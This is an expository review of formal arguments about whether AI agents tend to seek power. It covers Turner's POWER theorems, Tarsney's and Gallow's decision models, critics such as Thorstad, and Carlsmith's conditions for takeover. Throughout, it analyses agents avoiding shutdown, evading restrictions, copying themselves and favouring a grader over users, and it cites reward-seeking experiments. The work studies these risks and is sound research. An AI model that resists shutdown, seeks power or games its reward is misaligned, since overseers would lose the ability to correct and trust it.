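The weakness of this argument is that the copy has to match exactly, step by step. If we remove the left hallway again, the agent reaches L one step sooner than it can reach X, and no swap of names will make the visits match. Proposition 6.9 then doesn't apply. With independent uniform rewards, we can still calculate the answer directly. Going left is worth L's reward per step, while going right is worth

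(1 − γ) × (the hallway's reward) + γ × (the best of X, Y and Z),

and the chance that this is higher works out as 1/2 + γ/4. A very impatient agent is about equally likely to go either way, and a very patient one goes right three times in four. Turner and colleagues say that the symmetries their propositions require are hard to satisfy, and they prove a further result for patient agents that doesn't need the timing to match.

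That result concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an infinite future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Their average reward depends only on the proportion of time they spend in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call a set of these proportions a *recurrent state distribution*. Staying at L for ever produces one, and alternating between two states produces another.

**Theorem 6.13.** Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns the agent can reach from its present state. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and the patterns in D and D′ share no states with the other patterns worth considering. Then ending up in D is optimal for at least as many reward functions as ending up in D′.

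The fork without the left hallway satisfies these conditions, with X, Y and Z making up D and L making up D′. The theorem also implies that such an agent tends not to stay forever in any one state if it has others to choose from. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that never changes, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns. So for most reward functions it is best not to run straight into a ghost, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring. If the "game over" state is instead one in which engineers have turned a robot off, the theorem implies that patient optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

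The implication is about where the agent ends up staying, so a robot crossing a room may well pass through a spot where it could have stood idle forever. But the robot can't come back from shutdown, so it can avoid staying there only by never entering it.

### What the count does with costs

Long-run averages ignore one-time losses. Suppose the hallway to X, Y and Z has a fixed reward of −10, while the four outcomes still have random rewards between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, this penalty contributes −1 per step and the agent never goes right. At γ = 0.99, it contributes −0.1 and the agent goes right about 64 percent of the time. At γ = 1, the penalty has no effect and the figure returns to 75 percent. Theorem 6.13 therefore applies however large the penalty is, because an infinitely patient agent can recover any finite loss.

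The results that hold at every discount rate treat penalties differently, because reassigning the rewards also moves the −10. The fork with one hallway has six states, including the start, so the −10 falls on the hallway in only a sixth of the permutations. Many real penalties are attached to the act of acquiring power, such as a prison sentence for a failed theft, and apply whatever the agent's goal is. Counting over all permutations doesn't hold these penalties fixed, so it can't show that power is worth acquiring despite them.

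### When seeking POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues prove that defining POWER as an average of optimal values does not guarantee that optimal policies tend to seek it. In their counterexample, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet with independent uniform rewards the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two-thirds.

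A simple road map gives the same numbers. A traveller wants to settle in one of three towns. One road leads to the first town, where she can stay or continue to a junction that connects to the other two. Another road goes straight to the junction, from which she can't get back to the first town. For a very patient traveller, the first town has a POWER of 3/4 because she can still settle in any of the three towns from there, while the junction has a POWER of 2/3 because she can reach only two. But she knows which town she likes best, and two times out of three it will be one of those beyond the junction. In those cases, going through the first town only delays her.

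POWER averages over goals, so it depends on how much a traveller gains from the first town when she likes it best, whereas counting the goals for which a road is optimal leaves out the size of that gain. If she had to set out before knowing her own taste, a patient traveller would choose the first town. Since she does know, the extra option is worth nothing to her two times out of three, and even a one-step delay is a reason to skip it.

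The environment doesn't contradict Theorem 6.13, because the two roads lead to some of the same places and the theorem requires sets that don't overlap. The theorem applies when each choice permanently rules out the outcomes the other would allow, as shutdown does. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The result is less useful for everyday decisions about whether to gather a resource first, since the agent can often reach the same goal with or without the resource.

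POWER can also overstate what an agent is able to do. Some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, but Turner and colleagues point out that it would be odd to say you have the power to win. They describe an environment with a vast number of actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to the first of three outcomes, one leads to the second, and all the rest lead to the third. With uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. But an agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can count on only the third outcome in the second state, which is worth 1/2 on average, so it is better off in the first. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that uses the policies an agent would actually come up with.

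### What the theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the whole state, while most real tasks hide part of the state and learned policies are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the approach to other ways of making decisions. Turner and colleagues also warn that counting every permutation equally may not reflect which reward functions people are likely to write, since designers usually try to specify good ones.

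Chance can also break the required symmetry. Suppose in our fork that going left always leads to L, but an agent that heads for X, Y or Z has a 10 percent chance of ending up at one of the others. Swapping names can't turn a certain outcome into one with a 90 percent chance, so Theorem 6.13 no longer applies. Going right may well still be better for most goals, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Turner and colleagues hope that later work will cover environments that are only "almost similar".

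Resources appear in their paper only in a conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate them to the detriment of others. To connect POWER with money, we could treat every combination of a bank balance and a situation as a state. Compare an agent that has $2 with one in the same situation that has $1, and suppose neither can earn more. If the richer agent can throw away a dollar in the same step as it spends one, swapping the labels "$1" and "$2" turns everything the poorer agent could do into something the richer one could do. By Proposition 6.6, the richer agent then has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. If it can't throw money away, the swap may not work. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent avoids this problem because it can always leave resources in reserve. In both models, more wealth means more options only because the agent can ignore the surplus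 without penalty.

The second half of the conjecture, about harm to others, is further from proof. A Markov decision process has one decision-maker, and everyone else is part of the rule that determines the next state. Earlier researchers found that an agent behaves like an adversary if it minimises a human player's influence over a game, and is helpful if it maximises that influence. The agents in these theorems have neither aim. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents.

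## Comparing sets of options when neither contains the other

Most real choices open some options and close others. A student who goes to medical school can later become a surgeon, but she gives up the years she would need to become a concert violinist. Neither set of options contains the other, so the proof that an extra option never hurts when nothing is given up to get it doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues handled some such cases by swapping the names of outcomes, but this works only in environments with the right symmetries. Tarsney and Gallow start from more general models of choice and ask what an agent will probably do if we know nothing about its goals.

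### Menus of lotteries

Suppose a travel agency sells mystery trips to Athens, Berlin or Cairo. Each ticket lets the traveller choose from a set of lotteries over the three cities. One ticket might offer a sure trip to Athens or a coin flip between Berlin and Cairo. She can also choose between these two at random, with whatever odds she likes, and so get any mixture of them. If we draw each lottery as a point in a triangle with a city at each corner, this ticket covers the straight line between its two points. A ticket with three or more lotteries usually covers an area.

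Tarsney's decision trees work like these tickets, since each comes down to a set of available lotteries. To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he imagines a *random agent*, whose utility function comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities in a different order.
- The distribution doesn't rule out any range of utilities for any outcome.
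- The agent has no chance of being indifferent between all the outcomes.

The random agent picks at random when two options tie. It is also certain that its utilities won't change, so premise 4 again holds by assumption. Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or evenly spread, because ignorance alone wouldn't justify either assumption.

He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence, based on how a random agent chooses between a higher-ranked decision tree and a lower-ranked one. A ranking of decision trees is *weakly convergent* if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked tree, *strictly convergent* if it is more likely to, and *absolutely convergent* if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

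### Four ways to have more power

In this framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways, described below in terms of tickets.

| Relation | Ticket 1 gives more power than ticket 2 if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery on ticket 2 and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery on ticket 2 lies inside the area that ticket 1 covers, away from its edges | Absolute |
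| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once we swap some of the city names on ticket 2 | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once we swap some of the city names on ticket 2 | Strict |

Suppose one set of options contains the other, as when a traveller chooses between a ticket to Athens and a ticket that lets her pick Athens or Berlin. If she prefers Berlin, she takes the second ticket. If she prefers Athens, the tickets are worth the same to her and she picks at random. So if she is equally likely to prefer either city, and is never indifferent between them, she takes the second ticket three times out of four. Convergence is strict but not absolute, because the extra option is useless to the half of travellers who prefer Athens.

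Interiority removes this exception. Suppose one ticket gives each city a probability of 1/3 and leaves the traveller no choice. Another, the *boost ticket*, lets her name a city, which she then gets with probability 3/5, while the other two have probability 1/5 each. She can make her favourite city more likely than it is with the first ticket, so she strictly prefers the boost ticket unless she is indifferent between all three cities.

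She would also accept some risk to get the boost ticket. Set the value of her favourite city at 1 and of her least favourite at 0. If she likes two cities equally and dislikes the third, the ticket without a choice is worth 2/3 to her and the boost ticket is worth 4/5. She would therefore still prefer the boost ticket if it came with a nearly one-in-six chance of being sent straight to the city she dislikes. Travellers with any other preferences would accept an even larger risk.

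This result comes closest to proving premise 3 without depending on the agent's goals, but it may support only a very small sacrifice. Tarsney shows only that if one tree is more powerful than another by interiority, every random agent will run *some* risk to get it. Under inclusion, only some agents will.

Tarsney applies these results to several items on Omohundro and Bostrom's lists. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one over what happens without it. A surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival ranks above destruction by inclusion, and usually by interiority as well. This argument is somewhat idealised, since other people may treat an idle agent differently from a dead one. The argument for money, energy and computing power is more idealised, because it assumes that they help with any goal. Tarsney also concedes that real options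 will rarely, if ever, satisfy inclusion or interiority exactly.

### Swapping the names

Permuted inclusion applies more widely because it doesn't depend on which particular outcomes the agent can bring about. A ticket to Athens and a ticket to Berlin give the traveller equal power in this sense, and a choice between Berlin and Cairo gives her more power than a ticket to Athens. Weak convergence follows because a random agent is as likely to prefer Athens as Berlin, so swapping the names can't change the odds, and adding lotteries after the swap can't make a ticket worse.

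Tarsney shows with an example that it doesn't give strict convergence. In our terms, one ticket is a fixed lottery and the other offers a choice of two:

| Ticket | Athens | Berlin | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Choice, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Choice, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping Athens and Berlin turns the fixed lottery into the first lottery on the other ticket, so the other ticket gives more power by permuted inclusion. But Cairo has the same probability in every lottery, so the traveller only has to compare Athens with Berlin. If she prefers Athens, she wants the fixed ticket, and if she prefers Berlin, she wants the second lottery on the other ticket. The two preferences are equally likely. The first lottery is never her favourite, so including it gives no one a reason to choose that ticket.

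Permuted interiority prevents this by requiring the more powerful ticket to extend past the swapped lottery in every direction. Suppose the fixed ticket now gives Athens 60 percent and the other two cities 20 percent each. The other ticket offers three lotteries, with these percentages:

| Lottery | Athens | Berlin | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

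Swapping Athens and Berlin turns the fixed lottery into 20, 60 and 20, which is the average of the three lotteries and so lies in the middle of the triangle they form. All travellers who prefer Berlin to Athens want the ticket with a choice, and so do some who prefer Athens. If a traveller values Athens at 0.5, Berlin at 0.45 and Cairo at 1, the fixed ticket is worth 0.59 to her, while lottery 1 is worth 0.62 because it gives her a better chance of Cairo. Travellers like her give the ticket with a choice a majority, so convergence is strict. With independent utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 57 percent of travellers choose that ticket. Convergence isn't absolute, because someone who cares only about Athens still wants the fixed ticket.

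### Why no complete ranking works

The four relations leave many pairs of tickets unranked. Suppose the agency also sells a *veto ticket*, which lets the traveller rule out one city and then chooses between the other two by coin flip. None of the relations determines whether this ticket gives her more power than the boost ticket, which lets her raise one city's probability to 3/5.

The veto ticket can remove a city altogether, which the boost ticket can't, and the boost ticket can make a city more than 50 percent likely, which the veto ticket can't. Swapping names doesn't help, because each ticket already treats all three cities alike. Tarsney uses a general version of this choice, with any number of outcomes from three upwards, to prove that no complete ranking can predict what random agents will do. His proof compares two kinds of agent:

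| Traveller | Veto ticket | Boost ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: two cities worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: one city worth 1, two worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An easily pleased traveller takes the veto ticket, mainly to avoid the one bad outcome, while one who is hard to please takes the boost ticket, mainly to reach the one good outcome.

Most travellers will be somewhere in between. If a traveller's favourite city is worth 1, her least favourite 0 and the remaining one m, the veto ticket is worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost ticket is worth 3/5 + m/5. The veto ticket is better when m is above 1/3. If utilities are independent and evenly spread, m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so two-thirds of travellers prefer the veto ticket.

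But Tarsney's three conditions don't imply that utilities are evenly spread. They also allow a distribution in which 99 percent of travellers are hard to please, and then nearly everyone wants the boost ticket. A complete ranking must place one ticket above the other or rank them equally, and for any such ranking we can choose a distribution that makes its prediction wrong.

The difficulty also affects numerical measures of power. Tarsney considers averaging the highest probability the agent can give to each event it might want to bring about, such as ending up in either Athens or Cairo. With three cities there are eight events, counting the impossible event and the certain one, and the average is about 0.69 for the veto ticket and 0.65 for the boost ticket. This seems a reasonable definition of power, but it ranks the veto ticket higher even when almost every traveller would choose the boost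 ticket. POWER wouldn't settle the matter either, because its scores depend on which distribution of goals we average over.

Which set of options an agent prefers also depends on how many outcomes it regards as good or bad. An agent that regards most outcomes as roughly equal and a few as exceptionally good or bad will want control over those few. An agent that regards about half the outcomes as good and half as bad will want to be sure of getting a good one and won't much mind which. Tarsney concludes that any definition of power that ignores where an agent's goals come from will either leave some pairs of situations unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

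### Random desires about whole worlds

Gallow makes stronger assumptions about the agent's goals and finds less convergence. His agent is a hypothetical superintelligence called Sia, which assigns a number to each *world*, meaning each way that things might turn out. He calls its desires "sampled randomly" if they meet three conditions:

- We expect Sia to value every world equally, at some average μ.
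- For each world, a value above μ by any given amount is as likely as a value below μ by the same amount.
- Learning how much Sia values one world tells us nothing about how much it values another.

Together, these conditions make an agent that is easy to please exactly as likely as its mirror image, which is hard to please. Tarsney doesn't assume that the two are equally likely.

A lot then depends on how much detail a world includes. In a *small-world* decision, the same world might result from two different acts. The mystery trips are an example if the traveller cares only about which city she visits. In a *grand-world* decision, the description of each world includes what Sia did, so no two acts can lead to the same world. A small-world model therefore can't represent an agent that would rather not interrupt its calculation of pi, even to calculate more digits later.

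Suppose that for each world, Sia has an act certain to produce it, and that Sia also has one act with an unpredictable result. In a small-world decision, the unpredictable act can never be better than all the others, because Sia could choose the act that produces its favourite world. In a grand-world decision it can be, because Sia might enjoy being surprised. Gallow proves that for any act in any grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires would make that act the single best one. He thinks the grand-world model is the right one for predictions about real agents, because they live in a grand world.

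Grand worlds also make Tarsney's relations much harder to satisfy. If two acts have no possible outcomes in common, neither act's set of lotteries can include the other's, so neither inclusion nor interiority can hold between them. Tarsney accepts that absolute convergence fails if agents have preferences about their own actions, since some might hate seeking power enough to refuse it in any circumstances. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so the weaker forms of convergence may still hold.

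Gallow's main results about one-off decisions are three propositions.

**Proposition 3.** If Sia's desires are sampled randomly, Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A.

We can see why by reflecting Sia's desires around the average, μ, so that a world worth μ + 2 becomes worth μ − 2. The reflected desires are just as likely as the original ones, and they reverse Sia's preference between A and B. This holds in both small-world and grand-world decisions.

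With only two acts, each therefore has even odds. With three or more, one act can be more likely than another to come out on top. To show this, Gallow adds the assumption that the value of every world comes from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability of world W if Sia performs the act, and the sum is over all worlds. An act with a certain result scores 1. An act with four equally likely results scores 1/2.

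**Proposition 4.** With normally distributed desires, the probability that Sia chooses an act in a grand-world decision rises with the act's ‖P‖ if the other acts stay the same.

The expected utility of an act with many possible results averages many random numbers, so it usually lies close to μ. An act with a certain result can easily be much better or worse. If Sia has two acts with certain results and one with four equally likely results, it will choose each of the certain acts about 36 percent of the time and the uncertain one about 28 percent of the time.

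**Proposition 5.** In a grand-world decision with n acts, Sia chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

With three acts, this minimum is 25 percent. If the uncertain act's results are spread over enough worlds, its expected utility is almost exactly μ. It is then the best act only if both of the others fall below μ. Each falls below μ half the time, and both do a quarter of the time.

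Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or developing technology generally leaves less to chance. If Sia improved its own thinking, that might leave more to chance, because Sia can't easily predict what it would decide afterwards. A plan to wipe out humanity might also have unpredictable results, since people would try to stop it. Even a bias towards an act doesn't make the act likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to name 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to name either.

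### A bias towards more choices

Gallow finds another bias when Sia makes several decisions in a row. In his example "Take or Wait", Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes, Sia knows in advance what they are, and it cares only about which one it gets. It will take the first prize only if that is its favourite, which happens one time in ten, and will otherwise wait.

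A resolute agent waits because nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, while a sophisticated agent waits because it compares one prize with the best of nine. Gallow argues that both kinds of agent will, other things being equal, tend towards acts that lead to more choices, though one may have a stronger tendency than the other. This looks like the bias towards keeping options open that Omohundro and Bostrom's argument requires.

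His next example shows that such a bias can work against survival. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With ten rounds available, only one of the eleven possible plans takes the safe option immediately. If every plan is equally likely, Sia would play the first round ten times out of eleven.

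Treating the plans as equally likely exaggerates the effect, because the longer ones leave more to chance. Suppose instead that Sia's values for the possible endings, including a separate one for dying in each round, are independent and normally distributed. Sia then plays the first round about 64 percent of the time if two rounds are available, and about 75 percent of the time if there is no limit. Both figures are well above half, even though only playing can kill it.

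The example separates survival from having further choices, but it does so by assuming that an agent that takes the safe option never makes another decision. Safety would usually lead to years of further choices, and the same bias would then favour it. The example also treats death as one more outcome that Sia is as likely to love as to hate. This fits the assumption of random desires, but it conflicts with Tarsney's idea that a surviving agent can, by doing nothing, get whatever death would have brought.

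### The missing battery

From these results, Gallow concludes that if Sia's desires are random, we shouldn't think it more likely than not to choose survival, better technology, improved thinking or more resources. None of his examples contains an action that resembles gathering a resource, though his propositions cover such actions because they apply to decisions of any structure. But Proposition 3 compares complete plans, while a prediction about resources concerns the first step that many plans share.

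Suppose Sia can fetch a battery or leave it, and must then press one of four buttons. Each button produces a different result if Sia has the battery, but none of them does anything if Sia doesn't. The number of later choices is the same in both cases and the result of every plan is certain, so neither of the biases described above applies.

If Sia cares only about results, there are five possibilities: the four that the buttons produce and nothing happening. Each is equally likely to be its favourite, so it fetches the battery four times out of five. Proposition 3 is still true. Sia is exactly as likely to prefer "fetch the battery and press button 1" to "leave the battery and press button 1" as the reverse. But the plan it prefers to all others usually begins with fetching the battery.

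In a grand-world version, Sia may also care which dead button it presses. There are then eight outcomes with independent values, four with the battery and four without, and Sia fetches the battery only half the time. Having the battery no longer has an advantage because the model treats the difference between pressing two dead buttons as being as large as the difference between producing two results.

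The weak point is the assumption of independence. Pressing button 1 to no effect and pressing button 2 to no effect are nearly the same event, so an agent that likes one will probably like the other about as much. If similar worlds have similar values, and Sia cares mainly about results, the chance of Sia fetching the battery moves back towards four in five. Gallow is right that an agent may care about what it does as well as what it achieves. But giving every such preference the same weight as a preference about results makes resources look less useful than they would be to most agents we can imagine. The example still assumes that fetching the battery has no downside for Sia, so it doesn't settle premise 3.

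### Absolute power

Comparing different kinds of power is much less difficult if an agent can get nearly all of them at once. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For our traveller, this would be a ticket to whichever city she likes, worth 1 to everyone. This ticket includes every lottery on the veto and boost tickets, so nobody has to decide whether avoiding bad outcomes matters more than reaching good ones.

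Even absolute power, a free choice of city, isn't strictly better than a veto ticket for every traveller. An easily pleased traveller with a veto ticket can already guarantee herself one of the two cities she likes, so absolute power gains her nothing. Absolute power is better than the boost ticket for every traveller who has a preference, because the boost ticket can't guarantee or rule out any city.

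How much a traveller would risk for a free choice of city depends on what she would have otherwise. Suppose she holds a boost ticket and can exchange it for a gamble that gives her a free choice with probability p and otherwise sends her to her least favourite city. The gamble is worth p to her. If she is hard to please, her ticket is worth 0.6, so she should gamble when p is above 0.6. If she is easy to please, her ticket is worth 0.8, so p must be above 0.8. If she holds a veto ticket instead, which is worth 1 to her, she should never gamble.

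Complete control over outcomes is probably impossible, but Tarsney points out that an agent's expected utility changes only slightly when the lotteries available to it change slightly. If success meant getting any chosen city with 99 percent probability, the traveller who is hard to please would need about a 61 percent chance of success, instead of 60 percent, for the attempt to be worthwhile. Near-absolute power is therefore nearly as attractive as absolute power, and Tarsney thinks it would tempt most expected utility maximisers unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt required a very large sacrifice.

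A smaller prize makes the gamble much less attractive. If success only raised the chance of getting her favourite city from 60 to 70 percent, the traveller who is hard to please would need to be about 86 percent sure of success before risking the boost ticket. Advanced AI agents might face choices more like this one if they live among many others of similar strength, as people do now. In such a world, Tarsney writes, even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing more power usually carries great risks and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. He accepts that instrumental convergence might then be of relatively little use for predicting what these agents would do.

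## From possible goals to the behaviour of actual AI agents

Tarsney and Gallow study agents with randomly drawn goals, and Turner and colleagues count the ways of reassigning an agent's rewards. AI developers, by contrast, choose what to train a system on and what to reward, and they usually test it before releasing it. A result about most possible goals therefore predicts what AI agents will do only if training produces goals that resemble randomly drawn ones, at least in whether power would help achieve them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* covers ideal agents and leaves trained ones to future work.

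### Thorstad's objections to the count

Thorstad thinks the theorems of Turner and colleagues fall short at the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, and from there to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He argues that they mostly concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't simply switch off a system that was already trying to take control, but not why it wanted control in the first place. In the theorems, an agent with more power is just better placed to achieve its goals, and its goal might be to save the whales. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

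Thorstad then objects to the counting itself. In our earlier fork, with one outcome down one road and three down the other, a patient agent chooses the single outcome for one goal in four. If that outcome is shutdown, we can replace it with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, doing something harmless in each, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the agent can settle in any of them, then by the same count, it goes there for 97 goals out of 100.

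Thorstad thinks defenders of the counting argument face an awkward choice. If they accept the result, engineers could easily keep agents harmless by teaching them about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, they give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

The second answer seems right, and Thorstad has sympathy for it. If all 97 states share one value, there are effectively four outcomes again, and the agent enters Dreamland for one goal in four. But we also have to ask whether the three outcomes on the other road differ in ways the agent cares about. If they too share one value, the agent is equally likely to take either road. As with the dead buttons in the battery example, we need to know something about the agent's goals to count its outcomes.

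Thorstad's other objection is that we learn little about an agent by permuting its values. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers, and in 18 of them one of the crimes has the highest value. He will still help her, because he acts on the values he has. He wasn't merely lucky to end up with those values, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't have made him more likely to become a criminal.

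An agent that values shutdown most highly likewise has many permuted counterparts that don't, but those counterparts matter only if its training could easily have produced one. Carlsmith repeats a comparison he heard from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, yet we don't conclude from this that a car will probably fail to start.

This objection assumes that developers can steer training fairly well, and Thorstad admits that they make mistakes. Researchers once rewarded an agent for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He replies that these were simple systems and that language models understand far more about what people want. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer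 research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

In his earlier paper, Thorstad calls the opposite assumption the "wise fool problem", because many models describe agents that are clever enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. An agent could understand the reasons and still not act on them, but Thorstad says people who expect this have to argue for it. GPT-4o's answer isn't much evidence either way, since stating the right principle in a conversation is easier than following it throughout a long task with obstacles.

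### Retargetable decision-makers

One reply to the sceptics is that the theorems don't need ideal agents. In their sequel, Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B, based on adjustable settings, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if rearranging the settings can turn every case where it favours A into one where it favours B. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same settings twice, then the procedure favours B under at least n times as many settings as it favours A.

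Their simplest example is a *Pac-Man* player that can run into a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Suppose these are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six orders, and a fruit is best in the other four. A player that ignores the values and picks an outcome at random also survives two times out of three. The result is therefore very general, but the tendency to seek power that it describes needn't involve any motive, since even a player that wants nothing has it.

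A procedure isn't retargetable if it always runs into the ghost, or if it is too weak to reach the alternatives. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards can't send it elsewhere. If a better algorithm stays in the first room to collect a key, swapping the rewards for the key and a sword outside can make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and that sufficiently advanced ones will produce agents that seek power for most reward settings.

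They acknowledge that this doesn't prove anyone will build a dangerous agent. For example, a robot that makes maps for people should keep itself running, which isn't worrying if its goals are good. The reply also leaves Thorstad's main question open. If a training method is flexible enough to produce many kinds of power-seeking agent, developers can also use it to aim for something else, so we still need to know which settings they will choose and how well the results will match their intentions.

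### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. Other researchers had trained an agent in the game CoinRun to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fitted two goals equally well, getting the coin and getting to the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

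Suppose that an agent is in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. It can shut down, which gives it a reward once, or go to any of n other states that it can keep revisiting. If we start with a goal for which shutdown is best and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the n states, the new goal fits the agent's training behaviour just as well, because the agent never visited either state in training. If the agent is patient enough, the new goal makes it avoid shutdown, because it can collect the higher reward repeatedly.

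There are n such swaps, so each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training therefore favour avoiding shutdown. With nine other states to revisit, that is at least 90 percent.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent must learn a goal, its rewards can't be negative, and the new situation must be cut off from everything in training. If rewards could be negative, an agent might prefer shutdown because it would prevent further losses.

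The least plausible assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from all those that fit. Even if a company trained an agent to accept shutdown in thousands of situations, the theorem would treat its attitude to shutdown in an entirely new situation as random and independent of that training. Trained systems usually carry over some of what they have learned. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but it was a simple goal closely related to the intended one. To predict which goals agents will have, we need evidence about how training generalises, which we can't get by counting permutations.

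Turner came to agree with part of this criticism. Reward changes a network during training, but the trained network need not have reward as its goal, just as people can know that a drug would be rewarding and avoid it for that reason. He later wrote that his first paper on power mistakenly treated reward as the agent's goal, and that the paper with Tadepalli made the same mistake to a lesser degree. He also came to think that the focus on optimal policies was misleading, and said he had been wrong to dismiss a critic who told him so. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using their own utility function. On that view, the theorems' relevance depends on whether training produces such agents and what utility functions they have.

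### When seeking power would be rational

Carlsmith sets out the conditions an AI agent would have to meet before it could rationally choose to take over the world. It has to make plans and act on them. A language model may be able to write a good plan even if its behaviour in a particular case doesn't come from planning. The agent's search for plans also has to include ones that involve gaining power, and the agent has to keep following the plan it chooses.

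The agent must also care about results in the world, and over a long enough period for gaining power to help. Taking over the world won't help you get coffee within five minutes if the takeover takes longer than that. Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that plan and care about results, because such agents are useful. He is less sure how far ahead they will care. Someone who wants an agent to run a business for a year has reason to make it care about that year, but not about the whole future of the universe.

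Finally, the attempt has to be worth more to the agent than its best alternative, as with the employee who considers robbing her company. This comparison should use the prize the agent could actually win. You might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want to rule it after the nuclear war you would have to start to get it.

These conditions also apply to smaller acts, such as evading a restriction or copying oneself to another computer. A small act can help the agent within a single task, and a failed attempt may do it little harm. We should therefore expect agents to evade restrictions well before they find it worthwhile to accumulate power because power is useful. Evidence that agents evade restrictions is only weak evidence that they would seek power for this reason.

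### What varied training favours

Training might also make a strategy more common because it works, even if the agent never reasoned that it was useful. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work on many of them, such as working out what will earn a high reward and doing that.

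A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that each time a strategy earns a reward, training multiplies its weight by 1.1. A trick that works in only one environment starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If training uses only that environment and each strategy earns 100 rewards, the ratio is unchanged. If the same training is split among ten environments, each with its own such trick, each trick earns 10 rewards while the general strategy earns 100. The general strategy then gains an extra factor of 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, and ends up with about five times the weight of each trick. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, too, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before reward-seeking dominates.

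The same process could also favour gathering resources if doing so helped in most training tasks. But an agent that gets a fixed computing budget and a set of maths problems gains nothing from looking for money, so training would not encourage it to look. Unlike the counting arguments, which depend on possible goals, the selection argument therefore depends on which training environments developers use.

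In some experiments, training has made models more inclined to do what they believe their grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which side it favoured. Later versions sided more with the grader. Apollo Research also reports a related test of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, in which training the model to cheat for reward increased the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 percent.

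In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) didn't find the effect in a similar experiment with Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

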